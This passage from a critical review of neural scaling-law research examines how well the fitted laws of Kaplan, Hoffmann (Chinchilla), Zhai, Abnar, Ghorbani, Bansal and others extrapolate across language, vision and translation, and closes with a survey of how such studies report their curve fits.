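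Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their extrapolations could not all be right. Their compute law predicts that the loss falls as C^(-0.05), where C is compute. But if the number of tokens grows only as about C^0.26, their law for dataset size D implies that the loss cannot fall faster than about C^(-0.03). The two curves cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data should allow.

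The lines cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. Small changes in the exponents move this point by a factor of ten in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that at least one of the laws must fail at or before the crossing. They also conjectured, though the grid did not test this, that the crossing marks the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

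### GPT-3 and Gopher as larger runs

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about a third of the compute at the estimated crossing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* shows the training curves of 14 models, from 100,000 to 175 billion parameters. It reports that their lowest losses continued the power law in compute for two more orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure from the predicted curve. This was the first real out-of-sample support for the compute law. According to the paper's list of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would show continued gains.

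The original formula's accuracy is harder to judge, because the paper gives no numerical prediction error. GPT-3 also used a different mixture of text and read passages of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024, and both changes affect the average loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) takes its compute law for language from the GPT-3 results, with an exponent of 0.048 instead of 0.050. At GPT-3's budget, the older formula gives a loss of 1.76 and the newer one 1.73. The gap is under 2 per cent, but the curve is so flat that reducing the loss by this much takes about 40 per cent more compute. GPT-3 is therefore good evidence that the loss kept falling at roughly the expected rate, but weaker evidence for the exact constants.

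It also did not test the law for model size, which assumes training to convergence. Henighan and colleagues point out that the largest GPT-3 models had not converged, so deviations from the size trend are "not necessarily meaningful". That caution is fair, but a size law defined this way is nearly impossible to test on models too expensive to train to convergence.

In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the loss on several test sets fell along an approximately straight line on logarithmic axes for models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, deviated noticeably from this trend, which held on a collection of books but was far off on a set of news summaries. *Scaling Language Models* suggests that either Gopher was undertrained or the power law does not hold at that scale. The joint equation of Kaplan and colleagues already implied the first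 explanation, since loss should flatten when a model keeps growing while its data stays fixed, and Gopher was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues, a group that overlapped with the first, tested whether the same patterns appear outside language. They trained Transformers to predict images piece by piece, and also to predict video, image-caption pairs and the answers to mathematics problems. Fitting most of these data sets required a power law plus a constant floor, and the fitted values varied widely with the data. The exponent for model size was 0.24 and the floor was 3.12 per token for images of 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 0.13 and 2.20 for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

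The smallest images give the best evidence for the constant, because models with about a billion parameters came close to the floor, and the bend in the curve was visible without extrapolation. Fits against model size and against compute also gave almost the same floor, 3.12 and 3.13. For language, the researchers say that even GPT-3's results did not allow a meaningful estimate of the constant.

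They interpret the floor as the entropy of the data, the part that no model could predict. The mathematics results are a reason for caution, because the answers follow from the questions and so have zero entropy, yet the fits gave floors of 0.28 against model size and 0.14 against compute. The test problems were harder than those in training, so these floors probably reflect what the models failed to learn from easier problems.

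The best model size grew with compute at a similar rate for every kind of data, from C^0.64 to C^0.75. Henighan and colleagues were surprised by this and thought it needed a theoretical explanation. But they, too, read the best sizes from the lowest points of training curves, including points well before the end of a run, so some of the similarity may come from the shared method. They found the same crossing of trends in image models and suggested that the best balance between parameters and data might change at larger scales.

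Almost all of these results are in-sample. The boldest extrapolation is that near-perfect prediction of the last frame of a short video clip would take about 10^13 parameters, some 3,000 times as many as the largest model in the study had. The only much larger run was GPT-3, which tested the law for language.

### Three estimates from DeepMind

Hoffmann and colleagues returned to the allocation question with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, while many of the earlier OpenAI models had under 100 million. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, during a run. The other main change was to match this reduction to the planned number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the fact that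 the earlier study did not do this.

They estimated the best allocation in three ways.

In **Approach 1**, the researchers trained each model size four times, with planned run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and smoothed the training curves. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. They then fitted power laws to these sizes and token counts.

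**Approach 2** uses IsoFLOP curves. For each of nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOPs, the researchers trained models of many sizes, each on enough tokens to use up the budget. The small models lacked capacity and the large ones saw too few tokens, so the final loss was lowest at an intermediate size. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to loss against the logarithm of N and took its minimum as the best size. They then fitted a power law through the nine minima. This approach is now the most popular of the three, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that its parabolas bias the estimates even on noise-free data.

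Approach 3 uses the Huber procedure to fit all five constants of L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses from Approaches 1 and 2. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | Tokens for a model of 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 21 trillion |
| Approach 2 | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 27 trillion |
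| Approach 3 | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 94 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | a few hundred billion |

All three approaches imply that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. Resampling the runs gave a range of 0.46 to 0.53 for the first exponent in Approach 2, well below 0.73. The researchers also repeated Approach 2 on web text and on computer code, and obtained 0.50 and 0.53. Approaches 1 and 2 used different training runs, so their agreement is some evidence for the result. Approach 3 reuses those runs, so it adds another fitting method but no new data. Approaches 1 and 3 differ by only 0.04 in the exponent, but the amounts of data they imply for a trillion-parameter model, shown in the last column, differ by a factor of more than four.

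The exponents 0.34 and 0.28 are not comparable with the 0.076 and 0.095 in the earlier study, because only the DeepMind equation includes a floor on the loss. The fitted floor of 1.69 is close to the loss of 1.7 at which the OpenAI trends crossed, but the two studies used different text and tokenized it differently, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Deriving the best split

For a fixed budget, the five-constant equation gives the lowest loss where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) and collecting the powers of N gives N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β, and therefore:

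N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

E has dropped out because no choice of N affects it. The exponent for N has β in its numerator, so the best model size grows faster when the loss responds strongly to data. When β is large, a modest increase in tokens keeps the data term in balance with the parameter term, which leaves more of the budget for parameters.

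With the published values, β/(α+β) = 0.28/0.62 = 0.45 and α/(α+β) = 0.55, so with ten times the compute, the optimal model has 2.8 times the parameters and trains on 3.5 times the tokens. With G at about 1.34, the formulas give an N* of about 32 billion parameters and a D* of about 3 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOPs.

Hoffmann and colleagues report 40 billion parameters for this budget. Rounding is enough to explain the difference, since changing β from 0.28 to 0.285 raises the answer to 39 billion. An extrapolated optimum is therefore very sensitive to the third decimal place of an exponent. Approach 1 gave 67 billion for the same budget.

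### What the 70-billion-parameter model tested

The researchers then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. They chose a size at the upper end of their estimates for data and computing efficiency. The compute budget was about 190 times the largest one in Approach 2, so this was a long extrapolation.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. Its loss was lower on all 19 parts of the Pile, a varied collection of test text, and it correctly answered 67.6 per cent of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. This strongly supports the advice that, at this compute budget, a model a quarter of Gopher's size trained on more than four times as much text would be better.

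The fitted equation has weaker support. The table shows what the published constants imply for three ways of allocating roughly the same budget.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Optimum from the equation | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1.93 |

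Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 0.06 lower than Gopher's. That is only 3 per cent of the loss, but the same equation predicts that a well-balanced model could match Gopher with about a quarter of the compute. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 0.006 above the optimum, and any size from 15 to 70 billion parameters should come within 0.4 per cent of the lowest loss. Chinchilla's better results therefore show that Gopher was too large for its data, but not where the optimum lies.

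A comparison at one budget also cannot test an exponent, which describes how the optimum moves as the budget changes. Under the earlier formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, the optimal model for that budget is larger than Gopher, at roughly 500 to 800 billion parameters, depending on the batch size.

Hoffmann and colleagues compare Chinchilla with other models, but they do not compare its final training loss with the 1.94 that the equation predicts, which would have tested the prediction directly. They used some larger held-out runs to help choose the Huber threshold, but they report no prediction error for these runs. Because the runs helped to choose the threshold, they are also not an independent test of it.

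Some of Chinchilla's advantage also came from other changes. It used a newer optimizer, AdamW, and kept a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, this setup clearly beat Gopher's. The tokenizer and the mixture of text also differed slightly. With four times as much training text, Chinchilla was more likely to have trained on some of the test passages, so the researchers put more weight on question-answering tests. These differences probably do not account for the whole gap, but the researchers did not train a Gopher-sized model with the new setup, so their effect cannot be separated from that of the allocation.

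Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two rules at a smaller scale. At 10^21 FLOPs, they trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the best size by Approach 1, and one of 4.74 billion, close to the earlier recommendation. They used the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width for both, which makes this a fairer test than comparing Chinchilla with Gopher. The smaller model performed better. But the budget lies inside the range of the grid, so the comparison does not test extrapolation, and the fitted equation predicts a gap in loss of only about 0.02, similar to the variation that Kaplan and colleagues saw between repeated runs.

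Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. They also found that the best model size did not follow an exact power law even within their grid. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the lowest-loss points, the slopes differed, and the trend suggested that even smaller models would be best at large compute budgets. They left this curvature out of their equations, so the recommended sizes for budgets beyond Chinchilla's may be too large.

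## Training studies in image recognition and machine translation

Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. fitted their curves to the loss that training reduces. In image recognition and machine translation, developers usually care about a different measure, such as a pretrained image model's accuracy on a new task or the quality of a translation. Researchers then have to predict the training loss from scale, and that measure from the training loss. The second prediction has often been less reliable.

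### Image scores and the logarithm of data

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general data set before adapting it to a particular task. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tested how the amount of pretraining data affects performance, using JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images. Software had given the images 375 million labels from 18,291 categories, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained 101-layer ResNets on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full collection, then adapted each network to finding objects in photographs and to labelling photographs pixel by pixel.

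On both tasks, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of images. On COCO, a standard object-detection test, the score is mean average precision, which measures how accurately a model identifies and locates objects on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose from 31.9 after pretraining on 30 million images to 36.8 after 300 million, a gain of about 5 points for a tenfold increase in images. Sun and colleagues did not fit an equation or predict the results of a larger run. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, reports that Mahajan and colleagues also found logarithmic growth in 2018, using photographs from Instagram.

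The data sizes here span only a factor of 30, which is too narrow a range to distinguish a logarithm from a power law. A power law for the shortfall from 100, fitted to those two COCO scores, has an exponent of about 0.03. At 3 billion images it predicts a score of 41.3, while the logarithm predicts 41.7. Even at 300 billion images, the two forecasts differ by only 2 points.

Part of the rise also came from longer training. Each network made four passes through its subset, so a network trained on the full collection received ten times as many updates as one trained on 30 million images. Tripling the number of updates on the full collection raised the COCO score from 35.0 to 36.8 without any new images. The gain from switching from ImageNet to JFT-300M also depended on the size of the network, at 1.9 points for 50 layers and 3 points for 152. Sun and colleagues warned that they had based their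 training settings on experience with a million images, so their results probably understate the value of data.

### A curve that flattens at both ends

Four years later, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), also at Google, varied model size, data and training length together in *Scaling Vision Transformers*. They trained Transformers that cut an image into patches and process the patches as tokens, with between 5 million and nearly 2 billion parameters. The training images came from JFT-3B, a larger version of JFT-300M with nearly 3 billion images, and they repeated the study on 1 to 13 million images from the public ImageNet-21k collection.

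Their main measure was ten-shot error on ImageNet. The researchers froze the pretrained network, trained a linear classifier on its outputs with ten labelled images per class, and counted the mistakes on test images. They also measured the error after fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network using the full ImageNet training set.

They plotted error against compute and fitted a curve to the frontier, meaning the runs with the lowest error for their compute:

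E = a·(C + d)^(-b) + c

This is a power law with two extra constants. The floor c corresponds to the irreducible loss, and the shift d accounts for the guessing plateau. Without d, the predicted error would exceed 100 per cent as compute approached zero. Compute budgets ranged from less than one day on a single processor core to more than 10,000 core-days. A plain power law held over somewhat more than two of those four orders of magnitude, so c and d depend on the points at either end. The fitted constants appear only on the plots.

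Zhai and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually during a long run and, at several points, brought it down towards zero to obtain a finished model. A single run thus produced finished models for several training durations. This avoided the learning-rate problem that Hoffmann and colleagues later identified in the work of Kaplan and colleagues.

The results show why one resource cannot be extrapolated without the others. The figures below are the lowest ten-shot errors, in per cent, for three of the models at any training length.

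| Pretraining images | 5.5 million parameters | 86 million parameters | 303 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 48.4 | 28.6 | 27.8 |
| 300 million | 48.1 | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| 1 billion | 47.8 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
| 3 billion | 47.9 | 23.2 | 18.5 |

Training on a hundred times more images barely reduced the smallest model's error. For the largest of the three models, a pure power law through the first two rows would predict an error of 15.1 per cent at 3 billion images, well below the measured 18.5 per cent. Reaching 15.1 per cent required the model with nearly 2 billion parameters.

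A model with about 1 billion parameters had already reached an error rate of 15.5 per cent, using roughly 30 per cent less compute than the largest model. Zhai and colleagues noted that their largest models seemed to do worse than the power law predicted, and took this as support for a performance ceiling on ImageNet. But there were few runs at the top of the range, and poor tuning could produce the same bend. They also acknowledged that the curve fitted some tests badly, particularly one on breeds of cats and dogs, and might not hold beyond the scales they had studied.

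Zhai and colleagues fitted the curve to completed runs and report no test on runs left out of the fit. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) used JFT-3B to find the best width and depth for vision transformers, and compared predicted with measured ten-shot errors, including the error of one model left out of the fit. It estimated a data exponent of about 0.65, whichever dimension of the model varied. Held-out tests of fitted curves on JFT-300M came later.

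### Transfer gains that level off

In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) studied how far gains in pretraining accuracy carry over to other tasks. They gathered results from more than 4,800 experiments, most of which other researchers at Google had run for other purposes. The models came from three families of image network, had between 10 million and 10 billion parameters, and were pretrained on either JFT-300M or ImageNet-21k. The comparison covered more than 20 of these other tasks.

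Instead of relating error to compute, they related one error to another:

e_new = k·(e_pre)^α + e_floor

Here e_pre is the error on the pretraining task and e_new is the error on the new task. If e_floor is above zero, the error on the new task levels off above zero, however good the pretraining becomes. Most tasks followed this pattern. Accuracy on aerial photographs of land use and on microscope images of bowel tissue levelled off early, while accuracy on ImageNet kept improving for longer.

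The results scattered widely because researchers had chosen many different settings. Abnar and colleagues fitted the equation to the upper edge of the cloud of points, formally its convex hull. Every point on that edge is achievable. If a program answers each question with model 1 with probability p and with model 2 otherwise, its accuracy on each task is the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted by p and 1 − p. Mediocre runs do not move the edge, but it depends on how hard people had looked for good settings, and many of them had been tuning for ImageNet.

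The researchers in this study tested the curve out of sample. They fitted it to models with pretraining accuracy below 45 per cent, used it to predict the new-task accuracy of models between 45 and 50 per cent, and found small errors. But this test extends the curve only from a pretraining error of 55 per cent to one of 50, whereas the saturation value, the study's best-known result, is the accuracy the curve reaches when the pretraining error is zero.

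Such a long extrapolation is sensitive to small differences in the fitted curve. The curves 0.100 + 0.600·e² and 0.0125 + 0.672·e^1.5, where e is the pretraining error, differ by at most about 1.2 percentage points for e between 0.5 and 0.9, yet the first implies a ceiling of 90 per cent accuracy and the second nearly 99. Zero pretraining error is also unattainable on JFT-300M, where a fifth of the labels are wrong. Abnar and colleagues acknowledge that the curve should strictly stop at the lowest achievable pretraining error, but they ignore this limit for simplicity.

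The levelling off itself has better support, because some tasks stopped improving within the measured range. The researchers also found a likely cause by attaching the classifier to earlier layers of the network. For the bowel-tissue images, layers 5 and 6 worked better than the final ones. The later layers hold finer distinctions between the objects in the pretraining set, which help little in telling tissue types apart.

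### Why few-shot error is harder to extrapolate

Pretraining loss has one great advantage for forecasting, which is that training pushes directly on it. Few-shot error depends on the pretraining loss and on several other things as well. Suppose that the pretraining error falls with compute as E + b·C^(-β). Putting this into the equation of Abnar and colleagues gives:

e_new = k·(E + b·C^(-β))^α + e_floor

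As compute grows, e_new approaches k·E^α + e_floor. A few-shot curve may therefore flatten because pretraining is near its limit, because the new task needs something pretraining does not teach, or for both reasons. A single curve of error against compute is not enough to tell these causes apart, and they have different remedies.

Abnar and colleagues found that e_floor also changed with the pretraining data, and that it usually fell when the classifier had more examples per class. It therefore cannot be just the share of ambiguous images in the new task. A floor estimated with ten examples per class does not apply to a classifier given 25.

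A change in training settings can move pretraining error and few-shot error in opposite directions. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. Zhai and colleagues applied it much more strongly to the final layer than to the rest, which made pretraining accuracy worse and few-shot accuracy better. Abnar and colleagues traced the effect to information moving from the final layer, which the few-shot test discards, into the layers below. The best setting differed from task to task, so a laboratory that retunes weight decay between its small runs and its large one shifts the curve it is trying to extrapolate.

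With such settings fixed, Abnar and colleagues varied model size, the share of JFT-300M and the number of passes through the data, and the results all fell on one curve. Once pretraining accuracy was known, knowing the scale added almost nothing to predictions of accuracy on the new task. By contrast, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports language-model experiments in which accuracy on new tasks kept rising with model size after the pretraining loss had stopped falling. Several of those tasks used artificial languages with known probabilities, so the researchers could measure how close the loss was to its minimum.

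### Choosing the training images

All these curves assume that extra data resembles the data already collected. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked what happens if someone chooses the examples instead. They began with a perceptron, a very simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. With random examples, its error falls as 1/D. New examples add less and less information, because most lie far from the boundary and the classifier already gets them right.

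Data pruning ranks the examples by difficulty and discards some of them. The mathematical analysis gave three results:

- With little data it is better to keep the easy examples, and with plenty it is better to keep the hard ones.
- If the share kept stays fixed as the collection grows, the error at first falls exponentially but then returns to a power law with the same exponent as before.
- If the share kept shrinks as the collection grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept.

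The last result requires an almost perfect ranking. The researchers measured ranking quality by the angle between the true boundary and the boundary used for ranking. At an angle of 10 degrees, pruning a very large collection below 24 per cent of its size no longer helps, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46 per cent. The exponential curve then turns back into a power law.

Sorscher and colleagues tested data pruning with ResNets on three image collections: house numbers, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they removed a large share of the images from a large collection, error fell faster than the power law for random subsets. The gains on ImageNet were modest. The best methods of ranking images allowed them to drop about 20 per cent without losing accuracy, and most of the ten methods they compared did worse. The savings were larger with pretrained models, where fine-tuning on a tenth of CIFAR-10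 could match fine-tuning on all of it.

The horizontal axis of these plots counts only the images kept. Choosing those images required collecting the full set, labeling it for most of the methods, and training at least one network to rank it. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about how much computation training takes than about how many images a developer must gather.

Researchers also dispute whether the exponential curve can continue. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning fails when about 30 per cent or less of the data is kept, and reports that performance falls sharply in that range. The exponential curve depends on pruning this heavily. It is safer to conclude that a curve measured on random subsets predicts the value of more random data, and that a new curve should be measured when the method of selecting examples changes.

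### Translation forecasts before large neural models

Translators charge by the word, so developers of translation systems had an early reason to forecast the value of more data. In *Prediction of Learning Curves in Machine Translation* (2012), Kolachina and colleagues tried to predict the learning curve before anyone paid for the translations, using a small sample of paired text or none. Their paper is the source of the 30 machine-translation curves that, according to Viering and Loog, a power law described best. They studied statistical systems, which use counts from paired sentences to estimate how words and phrases correspond. They scored the systems with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

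Gordon, Duh and Kaplan applied the methods of the language-model studies to neural translation in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). Their models were small, with 393,000 to 56 million parameters according to Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). Their training data contained at most 50 million sentence pairs, according to Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022). These model and dataset sizes suit languages with little translated text.

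Later papers report this study's exponents differently. Sorscher and colleagues give 0.35 to 0.48, depending on the language pair, while Bansal and colleagues appear to place them between 0.25 and 0.3. Halving the reducible loss takes about four times as much data at an exponent of 0.48 and 16 times as much at 0.25, so when planning a data budget it is safer to take the exponents from the study's own tables, along with the equation they belong to.

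### Encoder and decoder

A translation Transformer usually has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues trained such models on 2.2 billion pairs of English and German sentences from the web, enough that the amount of data did not limit performance. They varied only the number of layers. In one series, the encoder grew from 2 to 64 layers while the decoder stayed at 6. In another, the decoder grew while the encoder stayed at 6, and in a third, both grew together.

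Loss against the total number of parameters did not fall on one curve, because a parameter in the decoder reduced the loss more than one in the encoder. The researchers therefore gave each part its own exponent:

L = α·(N̄_e/N_e)^(p_e)·(N̄_d/N_d)^(p_d) + L_∞

N_e and N_d are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, the barred values are those of a baseline model with 6 layers in each, and L_∞ is the irreducible loss. The fit used nonlinear least squares with a penalty similar to the Huber function. The published code starts from a single initial guess, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used 4,500. A single guess is less risky with only four constants and little noise, but there is no check of whether a different one would change the fit.

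The decoder exponent was larger on every test set, though the paper plots the values without listing them. For a fixed total N_e + N_d, the product N_e^(-p_e)·N_d^(-p_d) is smallest when N_e/N_d = p_e/p_d, which gives the best split of parameters between encoder and decoder. As long as the two parts grow in proportion, the reducible loss falls with total size at an exponent of p_e + p_d. A poor ratio multiplies that loss by a constant but does not change the exponent. Using equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers put about 55 per cent of the parameters in the decoder, very close to the best split. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) relied on this result and scaled both parts together.

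Ghorbani and colleagues then tested the equation out of sample by fitting it to the first two series and predicting the third. The predictions accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in loss. The researchers had also repeated some runs with four random seeds and found a typical spread of only 0.003, so the noise was low enough for the test to be informative.

The extrapolation was short, however. The largest model in the third series had about 3 billion parameters outside the embeddings, 1.7 times as many as the largest in the fit. Its encoder and decoder were each no larger than ones already measured, and only the combination was new. The test therefore supports multiplying the two terms, at least in this range. The product cannot be right at the extremes, because it implies that enlarging the decoder alone would eventually remove all the reducible loss, even with a two-layer encoder.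 The sum that Rosenfeld and colleagues used for model size and data avoids this problem.

### The origin of the test text

In translation datasets, one sentence in each pair is usually a human translation of the other. An English-to-German test set is *source-original* if the English came first and *target-original* if the German did. Translated text tends to be plainer and more uniform than original text, so it is easier for a model to predict.

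Kaplan and colleagues had found that changing the test text moved the loss curve up or down without changing its exponent, but in translation the exponent changed considerably. Ghorbani and colleagues estimated that the baseline model would have to be 2.5 times as large to bring the reducible loss below 0.05 on every source-original test set, and 11 times as large to do so on every target-original set. A developer who tested only on source-original text might conclude that there is nothing to gain from models larger than a few hundred million parameters.

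Machine-written training text had a stronger effect. In back-translation, a second system translates natural German into English to create extra training pairs. When Ghorbani and colleagues trained models only on such pairs, test loss stopped improving at a model size of about 400 million parameters and got worse in larger models. The system that produced the English had 380 million parameters. The researchers suspected that the two sizes were connected but did not test this by varying the size of the back-translation system.

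### Loss and translation quality

On target-original text, lower loss corresponded to better translations. For large, well-trained models, Ghorbani and colleagues could describe this relation with another power law, BLEU = c·L^(-p). The relation did not hold on source-original text, where loss kept falling as models grew, but BLEU scores also fell beyond a certain model size. BLEURT, a score from a neural network trained to judge translations, showed the same pattern, so BLEU's reliance on counting matching words does not fully explain the decline.

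Even on target-original text, loss did not fully determine quality, since models with large encoders translated better than models with large decoders at the same loss. This complicates the advice to favour the decoder, which is based on loss alone. The researchers had tuned the search for the best output sentence on the baseline model and used the same settings for every model, which may have lowered the translation quality of some of the larger models.

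Bansal and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between BLEU and loss, which is compatible with the earlier study's power law because a short stretch of a power law is almost straight. When they varied the amount of data, rather than model size as in the earlier study, source-original and target-original test sets gave similar exponents. A conversion from loss to BLEU that holds as one of these quantities varies therefore needs checking before it is applied to the other.

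### Noise, architecture and the data exponent

Bansal and colleagues produced 20 learning curves for translation, most of them from English to German. Each had ten data sizes, and together they ranged from 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. The models had between 170 and 800 million parameters. For a model of fixed size, they used:

L = α·(1/D + C)^p

D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, and C represents the model's limited capacity. When D is much smaller than 1/C, the loss falls as D^(-p). When D is much larger, the loss approaches α·C^p, and its excess over that limit shrinks as 1/D. For the standard encoder-decoder model, p was 0.285 and C was 0.057, which puts the transition at about 18 million pairs. Beyond that point, most of the possible improvement comes from a larger model.

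The researchers compared three architectures with about 300 million parameters each: the standard model, a decoder-only model, and a hybrid with an LSTM decoder. A single exponent fitted all three, so they concluded that a slightly worse architecture needs a constant multiple of the data to match a better one, as Hestness and colleagues had argued for language and speech.

Their own constants show that the rule holds only while data is the limiting factor for both models. The decoder-only model has a lower α than the standard one (1.817 against 1.969) but a higher C (0.11 against 0.057). By these values, the decoder-only model is better below about 9 million sentence pairs and worse above. Its loss levels off near 0.97. The standard model gets below that level with a finite amount of data, and beyond that point no amount of extra data would let the decoder-only model match it.

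A good fit with a shared exponent is also weaker evidence that the curves have the same exponent than fitting each exponent separately and finding them equal. Because α and C are free for each curve, adjusting them can mask moderate differences in p.

Filtering gave a similar result. The researchers started with about 750 million noisy sentence pairs from a public web collection, and one of their two filters kept about 300 million. Where data is the limit, the fitted constants imply that matching the filtered text takes about 1.8 times as many unfiltered pairs. The full collection was about 2.5 times as large as the filtered set, so using all of it would have done at least as well, but with more training compute. At large data sizes, the unfiltered text and both filtered versions led to about the same loss.

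This agrees with the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, although the two studies seem to conflict. A filter with a fixed threshold keeps a roughly constant share of the data, which in their analysis leaves the exponent unchanged. The shape of the curve changes only if selection becomes stricter as the dataset grows.

Back-translated text and random noise in the German target sentences did more harm. The noise did not change the exponent but raised the fitted limit from about 0.87 to 1.98, an increase that more data could not remove. The same noise in the English source sentences raised the limit only to about 1.0. Back-translated text lowered the exponent from about 0.28 to 0.19, so when performance is constrained by data, halving the loss takes about 38 times as many sentence pairs instead of 12. A larger back-translation system improved the other constants but not the exponent. Noise and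 back-translation probably affect the exponent differently because random errors cancel out over many examples, whereas a translation system repeats its mistakes.

For their out-of-sample test, Bansal and colleagues left out one model and accurately predicted its losses by combining this equation with the earlier constants for model size. The omitted model had two decoder layers and was among the smallest, so they did not predict a larger run. Others later used the same data to predict larger runs.

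### Which exponents can be compared

The table shows data exponents from four fits. Differences between them do not necessarily mean that some tasks benefit more from data than others.

| Study and task | Error measure | Equation | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, images | wrong first guess | b·D^(-c) | 0.309 |
| Hestness and colleagues, next word | cross-entropy | b·D^(-c) | 0.066–0.070 |
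| Kaplan and colleagues, next token | cross-entropy | [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D) | 0.103 |
| Bansal and colleagues, translation | cross-entropy | α·(1/D + C)^p | 0.285 |

The last two equations are equivalent when N is held fixed. The first term in the brackets of Kaplan and colleagues' formula is then a constant, and rescaling turns the formula into the one for translation. Both studies measured cross-entropy per token, so the comparison across domains is mathematically fair. Translation loss fell much faster as the amount of data grew.

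The gap may reflect irreducible loss rather than more efficient learning by translation models. Neither equation subtracts this loss, and leaving it in lowers the exponent more when it makes up a larger share of the total. A source sentence removes much of the uncertainty about its translation, while ordinary text stays hard to predict. Nobody has measured the irreducible shares directly, but if they were two thirds for a language model and almost zero for a translation model, an underlying exponent of about 0.3 for both would produce roughly these two values.

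The two rows from Hestness and colleagues use the same equation but different error measures. Error rate depends only on whether the model's first guess is right, while cross-entropy also depends on how much probability the model gave the right answer, so comparing the two rows reveals little about the tasks. Similarly, the exponent of 0.65 in *Getting ViT in Shape* describes ten-shot error after pretraining on a different dataset, whereas the older networks were trained on ImageNet itself. It therefore does not show that vision transformers use data twice as well as those networks.

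## Surveys of how scaling studies report their fits

Only a few of the studies described so far compare a numerical forecast with the result of a larger run. Three literature reviews from 2023 to 2025 help show how typical that is. One of them, *(Mis)Fitting*, recorded for each paper whether the researchers had checked their scaling law, although it defined "check" loosely.

### The counts in *(Mis)Fitting*

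Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer examined 51 papers for *(Mis)Fitting*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Most concern language models, and the rest cover image recognition, translation, speech, recommendation systems and programs that learn to play games. Some, such as the technical report on Meta's Llama 3, fit a scaling law as one step in building a model, and a few re-analyse earlier studies. The survey gives no search procedure or rule for including a paper, so its percentages describe only these 51 papers.

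| What the paper provides | Papers | Share of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 | 88% |
| A description of the training setup | 40 | 78% |
| Definitions of the equation's variables | 36 | 71% |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 | 57% |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 | 55% |
| Analysis code | 19 | 37% |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 | 33% |

Researchers described how they trained their models much more often than how they fitted the curve. The last row matters most for prediction, because anyone who has the measured losses can leave out the largest runs, refit the equation and see how far the forecast misses, without training anything. This cannot be done for two thirds of the papers, including those by Hestness, Rosenfeld, Kaplan and Hoffmann and their colleagues, who shared no code, scores or checkpoints (saved copies of a model). Besiroglu and colleagues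 therefore had to recover the Hoffmann data from a figure.

The survey's text is less accurate than its table. It says that 19 of 42 papers have analysis code, and it calls the 23 papers that do not describe their fitting "a little over half", which is true of 42 papers but not of 51. The total of 42 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

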